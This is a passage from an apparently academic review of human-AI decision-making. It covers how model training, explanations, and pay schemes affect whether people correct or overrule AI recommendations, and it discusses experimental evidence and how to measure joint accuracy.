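People may also stop following a model that disagrees with them too often. Amin and colleagues assume, as Mahmood and colleagues did, that people ignore the model when they are confident. When people are unsure, the probability that they follow it equals the share of confident cases in which it agrees with them. Suppose people are right on 50% of the cases they are unsure about and the model is right on 90% of them. If the model agrees with people on 90% of their confident cases, they follow it 90% of the time when unsure and are right on 86% of those unsure cases. If it agrees on only 60%, they are right on 74%, even though the model's accuracy on those cases is the same.

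Corrections are useful where people are unsure, and agreement builds trust where they are confident, but training a single model to do better at one can make it worse at the other. Amin and colleagues therefore train two models. One learns to match people's answers where they are confident, and the other learns the true answers where people are unsure. For each case, the person sees the recommendation of whichever model is more confident.

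They evaluated this on Mahmood and colleagues' photographs of objects and dogs. People alone were right 65.1% of the time.

| | Model alone | Joint |
|---|---|---|
| Standard model | 69.9% | 69.1% |
| Model trained to agree | 61.7% | 60.7% |
| Model trained to correct | 61.0% | 70.0% |
| Single model trained for joint accuracy | 65.0% | 70.9% |
| Two models combined | 82.6% | 75.1% |

Amin and colleagues report a relative gain of up to 9% over the standard model, from 69.1% to 75.1%, which is six percentage points. The photographs were real, and people had provided 4,644 labels for 500 of them. From these labels, the researchers simulated people's answers and confidence for the rest. They then used their theory to calculate the joint decisions, so nobody saw the models' advice. A second test, on college admissions, used entirely synthetic data.

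The gain is also weak evidence about equally accurate models, because the combination was nearly 13 points more accurate than the standard model on its own. It doesn't show complementarity either, since automation would have been right 82.6% of the time. The second and third rows are a fairer comparison because those two models differ by less than one point in accuracy. Their joint accuracy differs by nine points, and the model trained to correct people had the higher joint accuracy even though it lost some of their trust.

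The theory also implies that a model does no harm by repeating confident people's mistakes, because those people would keep their own answers anyway. But in the age-guessing experiment of Kovach and colleagues, people revised their estimates most when a prediction contradicted something they had been nearly certain of. If doctors behave the same way, a model trained to agree with them would miss some confident mistakes that another model could have corrected. Doctors would also come to trust the model because it imitates them, which is a poor reason to follow it on harder cases.

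### What a hospital can measure before deployment

A hospital can measure separation from the model's answers on past cases with known outcomes. It can calculate a compatibility score by running the old and new versions on the same cases. Neither measurement involves doctors, but the hospital cannot learn from the score which of the old version's tendencies its doctors had noticed.

Measuring alignment and the correlation of errors requires the doctors' unaided answers to the same cases, with their confidence, but the doctors do not have to see the model's advice. The measurements can require many cases. In their study of the four tasks, Corvelo Benz and Gomez Rodriguez sorted answers by three levels of human confidence and eight levels of model confidence, and used only combinations with at least 30 answers. Filling all 24 combinations would take at least 720 answers, and more if some combinations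 are rare. Establishing the correct answers for so many scans may be the most expensive part.

These measurements can also go out of date once doctors start using the model. In *As Confidence Aligns*, Li, Yang and colleagues (2025) had 270 people predict strangers' incomes alone, then with a model, then alone again, with 40 cases in each stage. People's confidence moved towards the model's while they worked with it, and the change persisted after they stopped using it. The shift was smaller when people learned after each decision whether they had been right. A hospital that recalibrates a model to fit its doctors' confidence may therefore have to recalibrate it again after they have used it for a while.

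The hospital cannot tell from past records alone whether doctors will learn where a new model fails, or whether they will keep considering its recommendations after disagreeing with one. To find out, it has to let some of them use the model on cases with known answers.

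## What explanations add to joint utility

Developers often add explanations to a model's recommendations, hoping to help doctors notice when a recommendation is wrong. An explanation might be a highlighted area on a scan, the words that most affected the recommendation, or a paragraph of reasoning. A perfectly rational doctor would learn nothing from it, because the software produces it from the case and the recommendation, and the doctor already has both.

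*Explanations are a Means to an End* (Guo, Ustun and Hullman, 2025) uses Blackwell's theorem to prove that an explanation cannot make a doctor's information more useful if she already has the case and the recommendation, because those two together determine the explanation. If she sees everything that the model uses, even the recommendation adds nothing. The proof assumes that the doctor knows how often every combination of signs on a scan occurs with each disease. No real doctor knows this, so an explanation can still help by drawing her attention to something in front of her that she has not used.

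### Three values of an explanation

Guo and colleagues define three values, which separate what an explanation could achieve from what it does achieve:

theoretic value = R(case) − R(nothing)

human-complementary value = R(case) − R(decisions)

behavioural value = B(with explanation) − B(without explanation)

R is the highest expected utility an ideal user could reach with the information in brackets. B is the expected utility real people reach.

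The theoretic value is the gain from making the best use of each case instead of giving every case the same answer. It depends only on the task, so it is the same for every explanation. The human-complementary value is the gain still available after people decide without the explanation. R(decisions) is the utility that someone can achieve by seeing only those decisions and knowing how often they are right. Researchers measure the behavioural value in an experiment that randomly determines who sees the explanation.

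The following illustration has 100 patients, and utility is accuracy.

| Scans | Patients who are ill | Model's recommendation | Explanation highlights |
|---|---|---|---|
| 30 with a dense shadow | 27 | ill | the shadow |
| 20 with a faint shadow | 4 | ill | a ward label in the corner |
| 50 with no shadow | 5 | healthy | the clear lung |

A doctor who calls everyone healthy is right for 64 patients. The best use of the scans is to call only the first group ill, which is right for 88, so the theoretic value is 24 percentage points. Without explanations, the doctor copies the model and does not take the faint shadows into account, though she can see them. She is right for 76 patients, which leaves a human-complementary value of 12 points. With explanations, suppose she notices the highlighted label on half of the 20 faint scans and overrules the model there. She corrects eight errors and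 changes two right answers to wrong ones, so she is right for 82. The behavioural value is six points, half of the 12 available.

The human-complementary value can never exceed the theoretic value, because an ideal user does at least as well with people's decisions as with nothing. The behavioural value can be at most R(case) − B(without explanation). This limit equals the human-complementary value if people already get as much from their decisions as an ideal user could, as the doctor here does, and is higher if they do not. If she had been right for only 60 patients without explanations and 88 with them, the behavioural value would be 28 points, more than the theoretic value. Guo and colleagues regard such a result as a sign of a badly designed experiment, since participants could have improved just by learning that most patients are healthy. The behavioural value can also be negative.

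These limits are hard to estimate for images and text. No two scans are identical, so an ideal user who had one recorded answer per scan would appear perfect. Guo and colleagues therefore group similar cases, and the estimated limit depends on the grouping. If doctors have information that the model lacks, such as a patient's history, the limit has to account for it too.

### Exposing errors or making advice more persuasive

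When every decision is either right or wrong, the behavioural value depends on how the explanation changes the correction rate c and the wrong-override rate w. With a again standing for the model's accuracy,

behavioural value = (1 − a) × (rise in c) + a × (fall in w)

In the illustration, c rises from 0 to 8 out of 24 and w from 0 to 2 out of 76, which gives 8 − 2 = 6 points.

An explanation that exposes wrong advice raises c, the share of wrong advice that people correct. One that makes all advice more persuasive lowers both c and w, the share of right advice that people wrongly override. If the model is 80% accurate and both rates fall by five percentage points, joint accuracy rises by three points (0.8 × 5 − 0.2 × 5), even though people have become no better at telling right advice from wrong. If people accepted all the advice, joint accuracy would equal the model's. A rise in accuracy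 is therefore weak evidence that an explanation helped people judge the advice.

*Does the Whole Exceed its Parts?* (Bansal, Wu and colleagues, 2020) lists eight early studies in which explained advice made people more accurate, but in all eight the model alone would have done better still. In one task, telling genuine hotel reviews from fake ones, the model was right on about 87% of reviews and unaided people on little more than half. When Guo and colleagues reanalysed an experiment of this kind, they found that highlighting the words that influenced the model's prediction raised people's accuracy by ten percentage points, while highlighting random words raised it by seven. Random highlights contain no information about the review, so the content of the explanation can account for only a small part of the gain. Presumably the highlights mainly led people to follow a model that was much more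 accurate than they were.

### Separating the explanation from the advice

In their own experiment, Bansal and colleagues chose cases on which the model was about as accurate as people, so that copying the model would not be enough. Some participants judged whether 50 beer reviews were positive or negative, others did the same for 50 book reviews, and others answered 20 questions from the LSAT, the American law school admission test. The models were versions of RoBERTa, a language model that predates today's chatbots.

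Some participants worked alone, some saw the model's recommendation and confidence, and others also saw an explanation. Each group had about 100 people. For the reviews, the explanation highlighted words that supported the model's verdict. In some groups it also highlighted words that supported the opposite verdict, either always or only when the model's confidence was low. For the LSAT, the explanations were short arguments that one of the researchers wrote for the model's answers, including the wrong ones.

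None of the explanations improved accuracy significantly over showing only the recommendation and its confidence. On the beer reviews, people were right 82% of the time unaided, 89% with the recommendation and its confidence, and 88% when an explanation was added. The recommendation and confidence added seven points, so comparing only the first and last figures would wrongly attribute a six-point gain to the explanation.

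Explaining the model's verdict made people more accurate when the model was right and less accurate when it was wrong. The exception was book reviews, where the explanation improved accuracy by 5% on cases the model got wrong. Bansal and colleagues suggest that most of these mistakes were obvious, since most unaided people judged the same reviews correctly. Participants may have learned from them to be wary of the model. When the model's confidence was low, showing arguments for both verdicts made people agree with it less but did not make them more accurate overall.

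Riedl and Weidmann (2026) reanalysed the data question by question in *Quantifying Human-AI Synergy*. They combined all the groups that saw advice, with or without explanations, so their results measure the overall effect of the advice. They compared joint accuracy with that of a perfect selector, who takes the model's answer whenever it is right and otherwise the answer a person would have given alone. The last two columns below are calculated from their figures.

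| Task | People alone | Model alone | Joint | Perfect selector | c | w |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Book reviews | 87.7% | 84.0% | 91.2% | 96.9% | 0.70 | 0.05 |
| Beer reviews | 81.5% | 84.0% | 88.9% | 97.8% | 0.73 | 0.08 |
| LSAT questions | 58.2% | 65.0% | 69.3% | 85.5% | 0.44 | 0.17 |

All three tasks show complementarity, but people achieved only part of the gain possible with a perfect selector. On the book reviews, people with advice beat the better of person and model alone by 3.5 percentage points, which is 38% of the 9.2 points a perfect selector would gain. The share was 36% for the beer reviews and 21% for the LSAT, where the advantage may not hold for new questions.

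The model was wrong on 23 questions across the three tasks, and on every one, people with advice were less accurate than people alone. Accuracy fell by an average of 10.9 points on the book reviews, 13.2 on the beer reviews and 14.2 on the LSAT. Unaided people would have answered 81%, 86% and 59% of these questions correctly, so they had much of the knowledge they needed to correct the model. The advice still helped overall because it raised accuracy on the far more numerous questions that the model got right.

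Guo and colleagues estimate that the explanations for the reviews contained almost no information that people's own decisions lacked, and argue that this measurement would have predicted that the explanations would fail. The measurement is a useful warning sign, but they acknowledge that an explanation can also help by directing people to information in the case.

### When people check an explanation

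Vasconcelos, Jörke and colleagues (2022), in *Explanations Can Reduce Overreliance on AI Systems During Decision-Making*, attribute such results to the effort of checking. A person can accept a recommendation, solve the case alone, or use the explanation to check the recommendation. Checking is attractive only if it takes much less effort than solving the case and would catch enough errors to justify that effort.

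Suppose a wrong decision reduces utility by 1, the model is wrong on one case in five, and both checking the recommendation and solving the case always lead to the right answer. Checking or solving is then worth an effort of at most 0.2. If solving the case takes an effort of 0.5 and checking a long explanation takes 0.4, the person will accept the recommendation unchecked. If a clearer explanation reduces the effort of checking to 0.1, she will check. If the case is so easy that solving it takes only 0.05, she will solve it herself whichever explanation she is given.

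The account therefore predicts that explanations will reduce overreliance, in the common sense of accepting wrong advice, when the task is hard and the explanation is easy to check. It also suggests why explanations made little difference on the LSAT, since following an argument about a logic question takes about as much thought as answering it.

Vasconcelos and colleagues tested these predictions in five experiments with 731 people. Participants chose which of four exits a maze led to, with advice from a simulated model that was right 80% of the time. The explanation drew the model's path on the maze, and when the model was wrong, the path went through a wall. On the largest mazes (50 by 50 squares), these drawings reduced overreliance. They made no difference on the smallest mazes, as predicted, or on the medium ones, where the researchers had expected a reduction. Written directions ("left,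 up, right") worked no better than no explanation, even on large mazes. The 15 people who saw the path turn blue after it crossed a wall accepted none of the wrong answers. Higher pay for right answers also reduced overreliance.

Few real explanations are as easy to check as those in the mazes, where a path through a wall proves that the answer is wrong. A highlighted word in a review doesn't prove an answer right or wrong, and a language model can write a plausible argument for a false conclusion. The maze results support the claim that people respond to how much effort checking takes, but they give no reason to expect that a typical explanation will reduce that effort enough.

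### Explanations written by language models

Fluent text can make advice more persuasive without making its errors easier to find. In *When Modalities (Dis)Agree*, Mishra, Holstein and colleagues (2026) asked 240 people whether the prices of used cars were reasonable, with advice from OpenAI's GPT-5.1. The researchers chose listings on which the model was right 75% of the time. When the model explained its verdicts, people accepted 74.6% of its right recommendations, compared with 69.9% without explanations, and corrected 37.7% of its wrong ones, compared with 40.0%. The drop in corrections could easily be due to chance. By the formula above, explanations raised joint accuracy from 62.4% to 65.4%, still below the 75% people would have reached by following every recommendation.

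Some participants also saw the model's recommendations based on the photographs alone and on the technical details alone. When these two agreed, people followed the overall recommendation more often. When they disagreed, people behaved as if they had not seen them. Mishra and colleagues had made the model equally accurate in both situations, so agreement did not make the overall recommendation more likely to be right. In ordinary use it might, and relying on agreement would then do less harm.

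*Fostering Appropriate Reliance on Large Language Models* (Kim, Vaughan and colleagues, 2025) found in an experiment with 308 people that links to sources had a different effect from explanations. Each question had two possible answers, and most people in a pilot study had chosen the wrong one. Participants saw answers from a fictional chatbot, with text that the researchers had generated using ChatGPT, and half of the answers were deliberately wrong. The last two columns are calculated from the measured rates, and the final column assumes that people would treat a more accurate model in the same way.

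| Shown with the answer | Right answers accepted | Wrong answers corrected | Joint accuracy, model 50% accurate | Joint accuracy, model 90% accurate |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Nothing | 67.2% | 21.8% | 44.5% | 62.7% |
| Explanation | 78.2% | 17.2% | 47.7% | 72.1% |
| Sources | 73.4% | 31.8% | 52.6% | 69.2% |
| Explanation and sources | 79.9% | 23.1% | 51.5% | 74.2% |

Explanations made both right and wrong answers more persuasive. Sources helped people accept right answers and reject wrong ones, even though people opened a link only about a quarter of the time. Sources alone give the best result with the less accurate model. Adding an explanation is worthwhile with the more accurate model because that model gives few wrong answers for the explanation to make convincing.

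Some of the wrong explanations contradicted themselves. One included the claim that more than two thirds of South Americans live in Brazil, but gave populations of 213 million for Brazil and 430 million for the continent. People accepted wrong answers less often when the explanation contradicted itself than when it was consistent. This fits the idea that people rely less on wrong answers when checking them is easy, since comparing two numbers takes little effort. But only three of the twelve wrong explanations contradicted themselves, and Kim and colleagues did not vary this deliberately, so those three questions may have differed in other ways.

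*Supporting Calibrated Reliance in AI-Assisted Decision-Making* contains both the best result for written explanations and a clear failure. In one of its experiments, 27 students solved visual puzzles in three steps. They were right 37.0% of the time alone, 49.8% after seeing a model's answer, and 48.8% after also seeing an explanation, which was either a heatmap or a text by Anthropic's Claude 3.7 Sonnet. The explanation raised their confidence but not their accuracy. Showing the explanation last separates its effect from that of the model's answer, but people who have already considered an answer twice may be reluctant to change it again.

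In another experiment, 80 students answered LSAT questions with help from ChatGPT-5, on a selection where it was right 60% of the time.

| Shown with the answer | Right answers accepted | Wrong answers corrected | Joint accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|
| Nothing | 62.5% | 27.5% | 48.5% |
| Probability of each option | 55.0% | 35.0% | 47.0% |
| Explanation by an expert | 68.3% | 36.2% | 55.5% |
| Explanation by ChatGPT-5 | 89.2% | 47.5% | 72.5% |

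The chatbot's explanations raised c and lowered w, which persuasion alone cannot do, and the students who read them were more accurate than the model. But each group had only 20 students, and the model was wrong on only four of the ten questions, so one or two mistakes that were unusually easy to spot could account for much of the rise in c. No group worked alone, so it is unclear whether the result was complementarity.

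A written argument may be easier to check against a written question than against a pattern of shapes, but this cannot explain why the experts' explanations, which were also written, helped less. Those explanations came from the study by Bansal and colleagues, who wrote arguments for wrong answers in the same style as those for right ones. ChatGPT-5's explanations for its wrong answers may have made the faulty step easy to see. If so, the benefit could shrink as chatbots' arguments for wrong answers become more convincing.

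## How pay and the cost of effort change joint utility

In the maze experiments, people accepted fewer wrong answers when checking took less effort and when right answers paid more. A hospital can rarely make scans easier to check, but it can decide what it pays its doctors for. To predict how pay will change joint utility, the hospital needs a theory of when people think a recommendation is worth checking.

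People who work with AI often describe choosing deliberately how much to check its work. *Looks Fine to Me* (2026) reports interviews about supervising AI agents, programs that carry out tasks on a user's behalf. Participants checked more or less depending on the stakes, the time they had, their interest in the task and their confidence in the AI. But the choice was not always conscious. One participant noticed a lapse in checking only after an AI had cited an article that did not exist.

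### Why a well-informed person may follow a worse model

In the accept-or-solve model, effort lowers the confidence at which a person accepts a recommendation. Holstein and colleagues point out that this leads to overreliance even when the person is perfectly rational and knows exactly how accurate she and the model are. In their version, the reward for a right answer is γ instead of 1, and λ and β are again the costs of effort and of an error. If the model's chance of being right is p_M and the person's is p_H, she accepts when

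p_M ≥ p_H − λ / (γ + β)

Suppose a doctor earns 6 for a right diagnosis, loses 4 for a wrong one, and bears an effort cost of 1 when she diagnoses a scan herself. The effort cost is 0.1 of the 10-point difference between a right and a wrong diagnosis, so if she is right on 80% of scans, she will accept a recommendation that has only a 70% chance of being right. Accepting it earns her 0.7 × 6 − 0.3 × 4 = 3, and diagnosing the scan herself earns her 0.8 × 6 − 0.2 × 4 − 1 = 3. She gains nothing from the extra work, but if she accepts such recommendations, her patients get a wrong diagnosis 30% of the time instead of 20%.

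Whether she is making a mistake depends on whose utility counts. If joint utility includes her effort, as it did in the original model, she is right to accept. Holstein and colleagues call accepting overreliance because they judge decisions by accuracy, which is what matters to a patient, who doesn't bear the doctor's effort. The rest of this section also leaves effort out of joint utility unless it says otherwise.

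Their remedy is a bonus, θ, for solving a case alone and getting it right. The two choices then earn, on average,

accept: (γ + β)p_M − β

solve: (γ + β)p_H − β − λ + θp_H

so she accepts when

p_M ≥ p_H + (θp_H − λ) / (γ + β)

The distortion disappears when the bonus, θ, equals λ / p_H. The decision-maker receives the bonus only when she is right, so her average payment is θp_H. For that average to equal the cost of her effort, λ, the bonus has to be larger than λ. The doctor in the example needs a bonus of 1.25, and she would need 2 on scans that she gets right only half the time.

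A bonus that is too large causes the opposite error. With a bonus of 2.5, the doctor would solve every case herself when the model has less than a 90% chance of being right, including many on which it is more accurate than she is. To set the right bonus, an employer therefore has to know how much effort a case takes and how likely the person is to solve it correctly. Both are hard to observe and vary from case to case.

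### What happened when people could earn the bonus

Holstein and colleagues tested the idea on 180 people, who had five minutes to classify up to 30 distorted photographs into 16 categories. People and the model were about equally good on ten of the photographs, the model was better on another ten, and people were better on the rest. For each photograph, participants saw the model's answer and a rough indication of its confidence. They could accept the answer or move to another screen and choose one themselves.

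Each participant had one of three pay schemes, each paying at most £1.80. The targeted bonus applied only when the model's confidence was below 50%.

| | No bonus | Fixed bonus | Targeted bonus |
|---|---|---|---|
| Pay for a right answer | 6p | 3p | 3p |
| Bonus for solving it oneself | none | 3p | 6p or nothing |
| Model's answers accepted | 50.5% | 13.0% | 19.9% |
| Accuracy | 64.3% | 63.2% | 65.3% |
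| Accuracy where people were better | 49.9% | 48.2% | 57.3% |
| Accuracy where the model was better | 81.4% | 84.1% | 87.1% |
| Accuracy where they were equal | 61.3% | 60.1% | 59.9% |
| Photographs finished | 25.4 | 26.9 | 23.6 |

Both bonuses made people accept far fewer of the model's answers, but the fixed bonus did not make them more accurate. One reason is that it was probably too large. Holstein and colleagues assumed that solving a photograph would take 20 seconds, and they set the bonus so that solving every photograph would pay as well as accepting every answer. People with the fixed bonus finished 27 photographs and chose to solve about 87% of them, which leaves at most about 13 seconds for each one they solved. Solving therefore took less time than the bonus was meant to make up for.

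Some people also gamed the bonus by choosing to solve a photograph and then entering the answer the model had just shown them. People with the fixed bonus chose to solve and gave the model's answer 45.4% of the time, compared with 31.8% for the targeted bonus and 17.3% for no bonus. The true rate of gaming was lower, because these figures include people who reached the model's answer on their own. But several participants wrote that they had copied the model's answer for the money. Copying may also explain why accuracy rose on the photographs where the model was better, although people officially accepted fewer of its answers there.

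The evidence that bonuses changed accuracy is weaker than the evidence that they changed behaviour. Holstein and colleagues report the accuracy differences in the table as statistically significant, but the targeted bonus raised accuracy by only 0.09 standard deviations overall and by 0.25 on photographs where people were better. With 60 people in each group, an ordinary test would find neither gain significant. The researchers gave more weight to participants with more precise results, and they seem to have counted those weights as additional participants in their test. Acceptance fell by more than 1.3 standard deviations, which any reasonable test would find significant.

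The targeted bonus also slowed people down. They gave about 15.4 right answers in five minutes (accuracy multiplied by the number of photographs finished), compared with 16.3 for people with no bonus and 17.0 for those with the fixed bonus. This matters much more to a hospital with a long queue than to one that wants every scan read carefully.

A hospital would struggle to run such a bonus, because it can't tell whether a doctor who agrees with the model reached her own conclusion first. Holstein and colleagues think the method would work best where employers log individual decisions and eventually learn the outcomes. They also say that workers should help decide how much extra mental effort is acceptable, and that employers should pay for it.

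### Whether higher pay for good results is enough

Employers more often pay for good results than for independent work. In Holstein and colleagues' condition, paying for results raises γ, which shrinks the distortion without removing it. Sühr and colleagues tested bonuses for good results with the knapsack puzzle and found no effect.

Participants earned £2 if their packings averaged at least 70% of the best possible value. Depending on their group, they received nothing more or an extra 2p, 10p or 20p for each percentage point above 70%. Someone who averaged 85% would earn £2.00, £2.30, £3.50 or £5.00. People scored 89.7% without a bonus and between 88.6% and 90% with one, and the group with the largest bonus scored lowest. Misunderstanding the bonus does not seem to explain these similar scores. Another group with the 10p bonus had to pass a quiz about it first, and scored only 0.9 points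 higher than the 10p group that took no quiz. That difference could be due to chance.

Sühr and colleagues conclude that bonuses are unlikely to shift the collaborative characteristic function. But they varied the bonus only for people who saw no recommendations; everyone else got the 10p bonus. Their conclusion therefore assumes that bonuses affect people at least as much without a model as with one. They acknowledge that nobody has tested how pay and the model's quality interact in this puzzle.

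That assumption is doubtful, because a recommendation gives people an easy way to avoid effort. Without one, they have to pack the knapsack themselves whatever the bonus is, but when they can follow a recommendation instead, pay can affect whether they bother, as it did in the mazes. The puzzle also left little room for improvement, since people already scored about 90% without a bonus. The null result is good evidence that paying people more does not improve their unaided performance on this task, but it is weak evidence about how pay changes their use of advice.

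However, pay and effort can't explain every failure to use a good model. Participants who saw recommendations could compare the values of the model's packing and their own on the screen. Some still submitted the worse one, although comparing two numbers takes almost no effort and each percentage point was worth 10p.

### Why paying for accuracy becomes more expensive as models improve

When a model is almost always right, a person who checks its work rarely finds a mistake. As models become more reliable, employers therefore have to pay more to keep people checking them. Hamsa Bastani and Gérard Cachon of the Wharton School call this the human-AI contracting paradox.

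*Overcoming the Incentive Collapse Paradox* (Yin, Su and Li, 2026) extends the argument to a wider range of payment schemes. It assumes that more effort raises the correction rate and that people never change a right answer to a wrong one.

In a simple case, a person who makes an effort e, between 0 and 1, catches a share e of the errors at a cost of e²/2. The employer pays a reward R for every right final answer. Effort changes the answer only when the model is wrong, so it raises the average reward by R × error rate × e. The person gains most, after subtracting the cost of effort, when

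e = R × error rate

Getting people to catch half the errors (e = 0.5) therefore takes these rewards:

| Model's error rate | Reward per right answer | Average pay per case | Errors caught in 1,000 cases |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10% | 5 | 4.75 | 50 |
| 1% | 50 | 49.75 | 5 |
| 0.1% | 500 | 499.75 | 0.5 |

The person's cost of effort is only 0.125 per case in every row. Pay has to be much higher than that because the employer also rewards every answer the model would have got right without checking. As the model improves, the employer pays more and gets fewer corrections.

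Yin and colleagues prove two general results. The first covers pay that rises in a straight line with the number of right answers, for people who value money in proportion to its amount. Sustaining any given level of effort then requires

average pay ≥ C / error rate

where C depends on the level of effort. Bastani and Cachon's result is a special case of this theorem. The second theorem covers any payment that depends only on which final answers are right and never falls when more of them are. For people who value money in proportion to its amount, the requirement becomes

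average pay ≥ C × log(1 / error rate)

The second limit grows much more slowly than the first as the error rate falls. When the error rate drops from 10% to 1%, the first limit becomes ten times as high, while the second only doubles. If people value each additional pound less than the one before, the second limit applies to the utility of their pay, so the amount of money has to grow faster than the limit.

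An employer might be able to avoid the conditions of these theorems. The proof of the second requires a single payment scheme to work at every error rate. An employer that knows the error rate can do better by paying for whole batches. In the simple case with a 1% error rate, suppose it pays 82 for a batch of 100 cases if every final answer is right, and nothing otherwise. The person's best choice is again to catch half the errors. The batch is then entirely right about 61% of the time, and pay averages about 0.50 per case instead of 49.75. But the person loses the whole payment if they miss one error, and a more reliable model would require larger batches.

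Both theorems also assume that pay is never negative. At the 1% error rate, fining the person 50 for each wrong answer would lead her to make the same effort as paying her 50 for each right one. Her fines would average only 0.25 per case, so a modest fixed wage could cover them. Few employees could accept fines that grow without limit as the model improves, but doctors face something similar when patients sue, which gives them a reason to check besides pay.

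Knowledge at Wharton's *When Better AI Makes Oversight Harder* summarises three ways firms might respond to Bastani and Cachon's paradox: delay adopting better models, let the model decide and accept occasional failures, or choose a less reliable model that keeps people alert. The article recommends models that are predictably strong on some tasks and predictably weak on others. Suppose a model has a 1% error rate, but all its errors fall in a tenth of cases, which people can recognise. The error rate in those cases is 10%, so a reward of 5 is enough, and the employer pays it on only a tenth of the work.

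### Paying people to catch errors that the employer already knows about

Yin and colleagues propose mixing in test cases where the model's answer is wrong and the employer knows the right one. The person does not know which cases these are, and earns a bonus for each one she gets right. Her effort then depends on how common the test cases are, even if the model rarely makes mistakes of its own. They prove that she raises her effort until the cost of a little more equals the share of test cases, times the value of the bonus, times the additional errors that this effort would catch.

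In the simple case, effort equals the share of test cases times the bonus. If 5% of cases are tests and the bonus is 10, the person catches half the errors. Bonuses cost an average of 0.25 per case, whether the model's own error rate is 10% or 0.1%. At an error rate of 1%, an employer could get the same effort at the same average cost by paying 50 for each real error that a person catches. But it would have to find the correct answers to ordinary cases, while it already knows the answers to the test cases.

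The test cases have other drawbacks. One case in twenty no longer produces a new decision, and someone has to prepare each test case. An employer can make test cases by altering right answers, but people may learn to recognise the artificial mistakes. Corrected past errors look more natural, but a good model makes few errors. Past errors are also safer in a hospital, where showing a doctor a deliberately wrong recommendation could harm a patient who is waiting for treatment.

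The method can work even if the test cases are imperfectly disguised. If people think an ordinary case is 80% as likely to be a test as it would be with perfect disguise, effort in the simple case falls from 0.5 to 0.4. If they can identify the test cases before making any effort, they have no reason to check the others.

A more serious problem is that the theory does not account for cases in which people override the model when it is right. If the question has only two answers and the employer pays only for test cases on which the model is wrong, a person can earn every bonus without effort by contradicting the model every time. She would also turn every right answer into a wrong one. Even honest people might become too suspicious of the model, because it would seem to be wrong more often than it is. With a very accurate model, joint utility depends mainly on how often people override right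 answers, so the employer should also include test cases on which the model is right and pay people for accepting those answers.

Yin and colleagues ran their experiments on simulated people who labeled survey and protein data. Combining test cases with a better choice of which data to label reduced the cost of equally precise estimates by about 80% for the survey data and 70% for the protein data. The method also did better than the alternatives when the simulated people responded less strongly to bonuses than the employer expected, but these people had no way to game the system.

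### Whether a better model can reduce effort enough to do harm

If an employer does not change what it pays, a better model may lead people to work less. *The Allocation of Decision Authority to Human and Artificial Intelligence* (Athey, Bryan and Gans, 2020) shows that effort can fall so far that the joint result gets worse. In the paper's theory, an employee and an AI both look for the best option. The AI finds it with a fixed probability, while the employee's chance of finding it depends on her effort.

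In the version where the AI decides, the employee's findings matter only when the AI finds nothing. The table uses one of the paper's examples, in which effort e costs the employee e²/2 and finding an option is worth 1 to her. It also assumes that she and the employer want exactly the same thing.

| AI finds the best option | Employee's effort | Either finds it | Employee's utility after effort |
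|---|---|---|---|
| never | 1.00 | 100% | 0.50 |
| 25% of the time | 0.75 | 81% | 0.53 |
| 50% of the time | 0.50 | 75% | 0.63 |
| 75% of the time | 0.25 | 81% | 0.78 |
| always | 0 | 100% | 1.00 |

The employer does best with no AI or a perfect one, and worst with one that succeeds half the time. The employee always gains from a better AI, because she saves more in effort than she loses in missed options. Only the employer is harmed, for the same reason that patients are worse off when a doctor accepts a recommendation to save effort.

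This extreme result assumes that the employee would find the best option every time if she worked alone. If the options she prefers are worth only 60% as much to the employer as the best ones, any AI that succeeds more than a third of the time is better than none. Athey and colleagues prove that a better AI always helps the employer if the employee's aims differ enough from the employer's, or if her effort does not fall too quickly as the AI improves. Otherwise, the employer may prefer an AI that is less reliable than it could be. It may even prefer one biased towards options the employee dislikes, so that she works harder to avoid them.

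Dell'Acqua (2022), in *Falling Asleep at the Wheel*, reaches a similar result for a recruiter who can either judge a candidate from an AI's signal or make the effort to find out the truth. She is always right if the signal is worthless, because she always makes the effort, and she is also right if it is perfect, without effort. In between, she sometimes accepts a signal that seems good enough but is wrong, so joint accuracy first falls and then rises as the AI improves. Dell'Acqua notes that if effort does not guarantee the right answer, accuracy is higher with a perfect signal than with a worthless one, but can still fall in between.

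To test this, he hired 181 professional recruiters to judge 44 job applications each, based only on the applicants' mathematical ability. The applications came from real people who had taken an international test of adult skills, so he knew who was good at mathematics. Recruiters received their hourly wage and up to $20 more for accuracy. Some had no AI, and others had one that was right 75%, 85% or 100% of the time. They knew how accurate their AI was and practised with it before the 32 applications that counted.

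Recruiters with the 75% AI spent more time on each application than those with the 85% AI, opened more of its sections, and followed the recommendations less often. They also got slightly better results, which Dell'Acqua attributes mainly to the more experienced recruiters. The difference was statistically significant on a scale that combined each decision with the recruiter's confidence in it, but not for the share of decisions that were right.

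Collins (2024), in *Human-AI collaboration*, worked out these shares from the published results:

| | AI alone | Joint accuracy |
|---|---|---|
| No AI | – | 72.3% |
| Less accurate AI | 75% | 75.4% |
| More accurate AI | 85% | 74.4% |

Collins points out that recruiters with the better AI would have been right 85% of the time if they had followed every recommendation. Their results imply that they overrode at least one in eight of the correct recommendations, and more if they also corrected some wrong ones. Their biggest problem was therefore overriding good advice, whereas the theory of reduced effort predicts that they would accept bad advice. More effort would have helped only if it had made them better at telling which recommendations were wrong.

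Collins also doubts that the difference in accuracy would replicate. The instructions described the better AI as performing "very well" and the other "well", so the wording may have affected recruiters as much as the numbers did. He finds the effects on time and effort more believable.

The knapsack experiment gives little evidence that people put in less effort as the models improved. Sühr and colleagues found no clear pattern in the time participants spent on each puzzle. But these participants earned a bonus for every percentage point and had a task that many people may enjoy, so they had more reason to keep trying than someone checking thousands of similar scans. A better model can plausibly make people work less, but neither experiment shows convincingly that it made their decisions worse.

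## Measuring joint utility in an experiment

Recruiters with the better AI did slightly worse than those with the weaker one, while people packing knapsacks did slightly better as their model improved. Differences this small can come from chance or from how the researchers ran the experiment. A hospital that wants to know what a model does to its doctors' decisions therefore needs a careful procedure:

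1. Find the right answers without relying on the people in the experiment. If their majority view counts as the truth, they get credit for the mistakes they share.
2. Choose the utility function before seeing any results, so that nobody can pick the one that favours the model.
3. Assign people at random to one of several models of different quality, or to no model. If doctors chose for themselves, the better doctors might choose the better model.
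4. Record decisions both with and without advice.
5. Calculate the human contribution δ for each model and, where answers are simply right or wrong, the correction rate c and the wrong-override rate w.
6. Calculate margins of error with people, not single decisions, as the independent observations. Statisticians call this clustering by person.

Clustering by person is necessary because someone who is good at one puzzle is likely to be good at the next. If each person makes n decisions and the correlation between any two of them is ρ, the variance of the average is 1 + (n − 1)ρ times what it would be for independent decisions. With ten decisions each and a correlation of 0.2, that factor is 2.8, so 1,000 decisions by 100 people estimate the average about as precisely as 357 independent decisions would.

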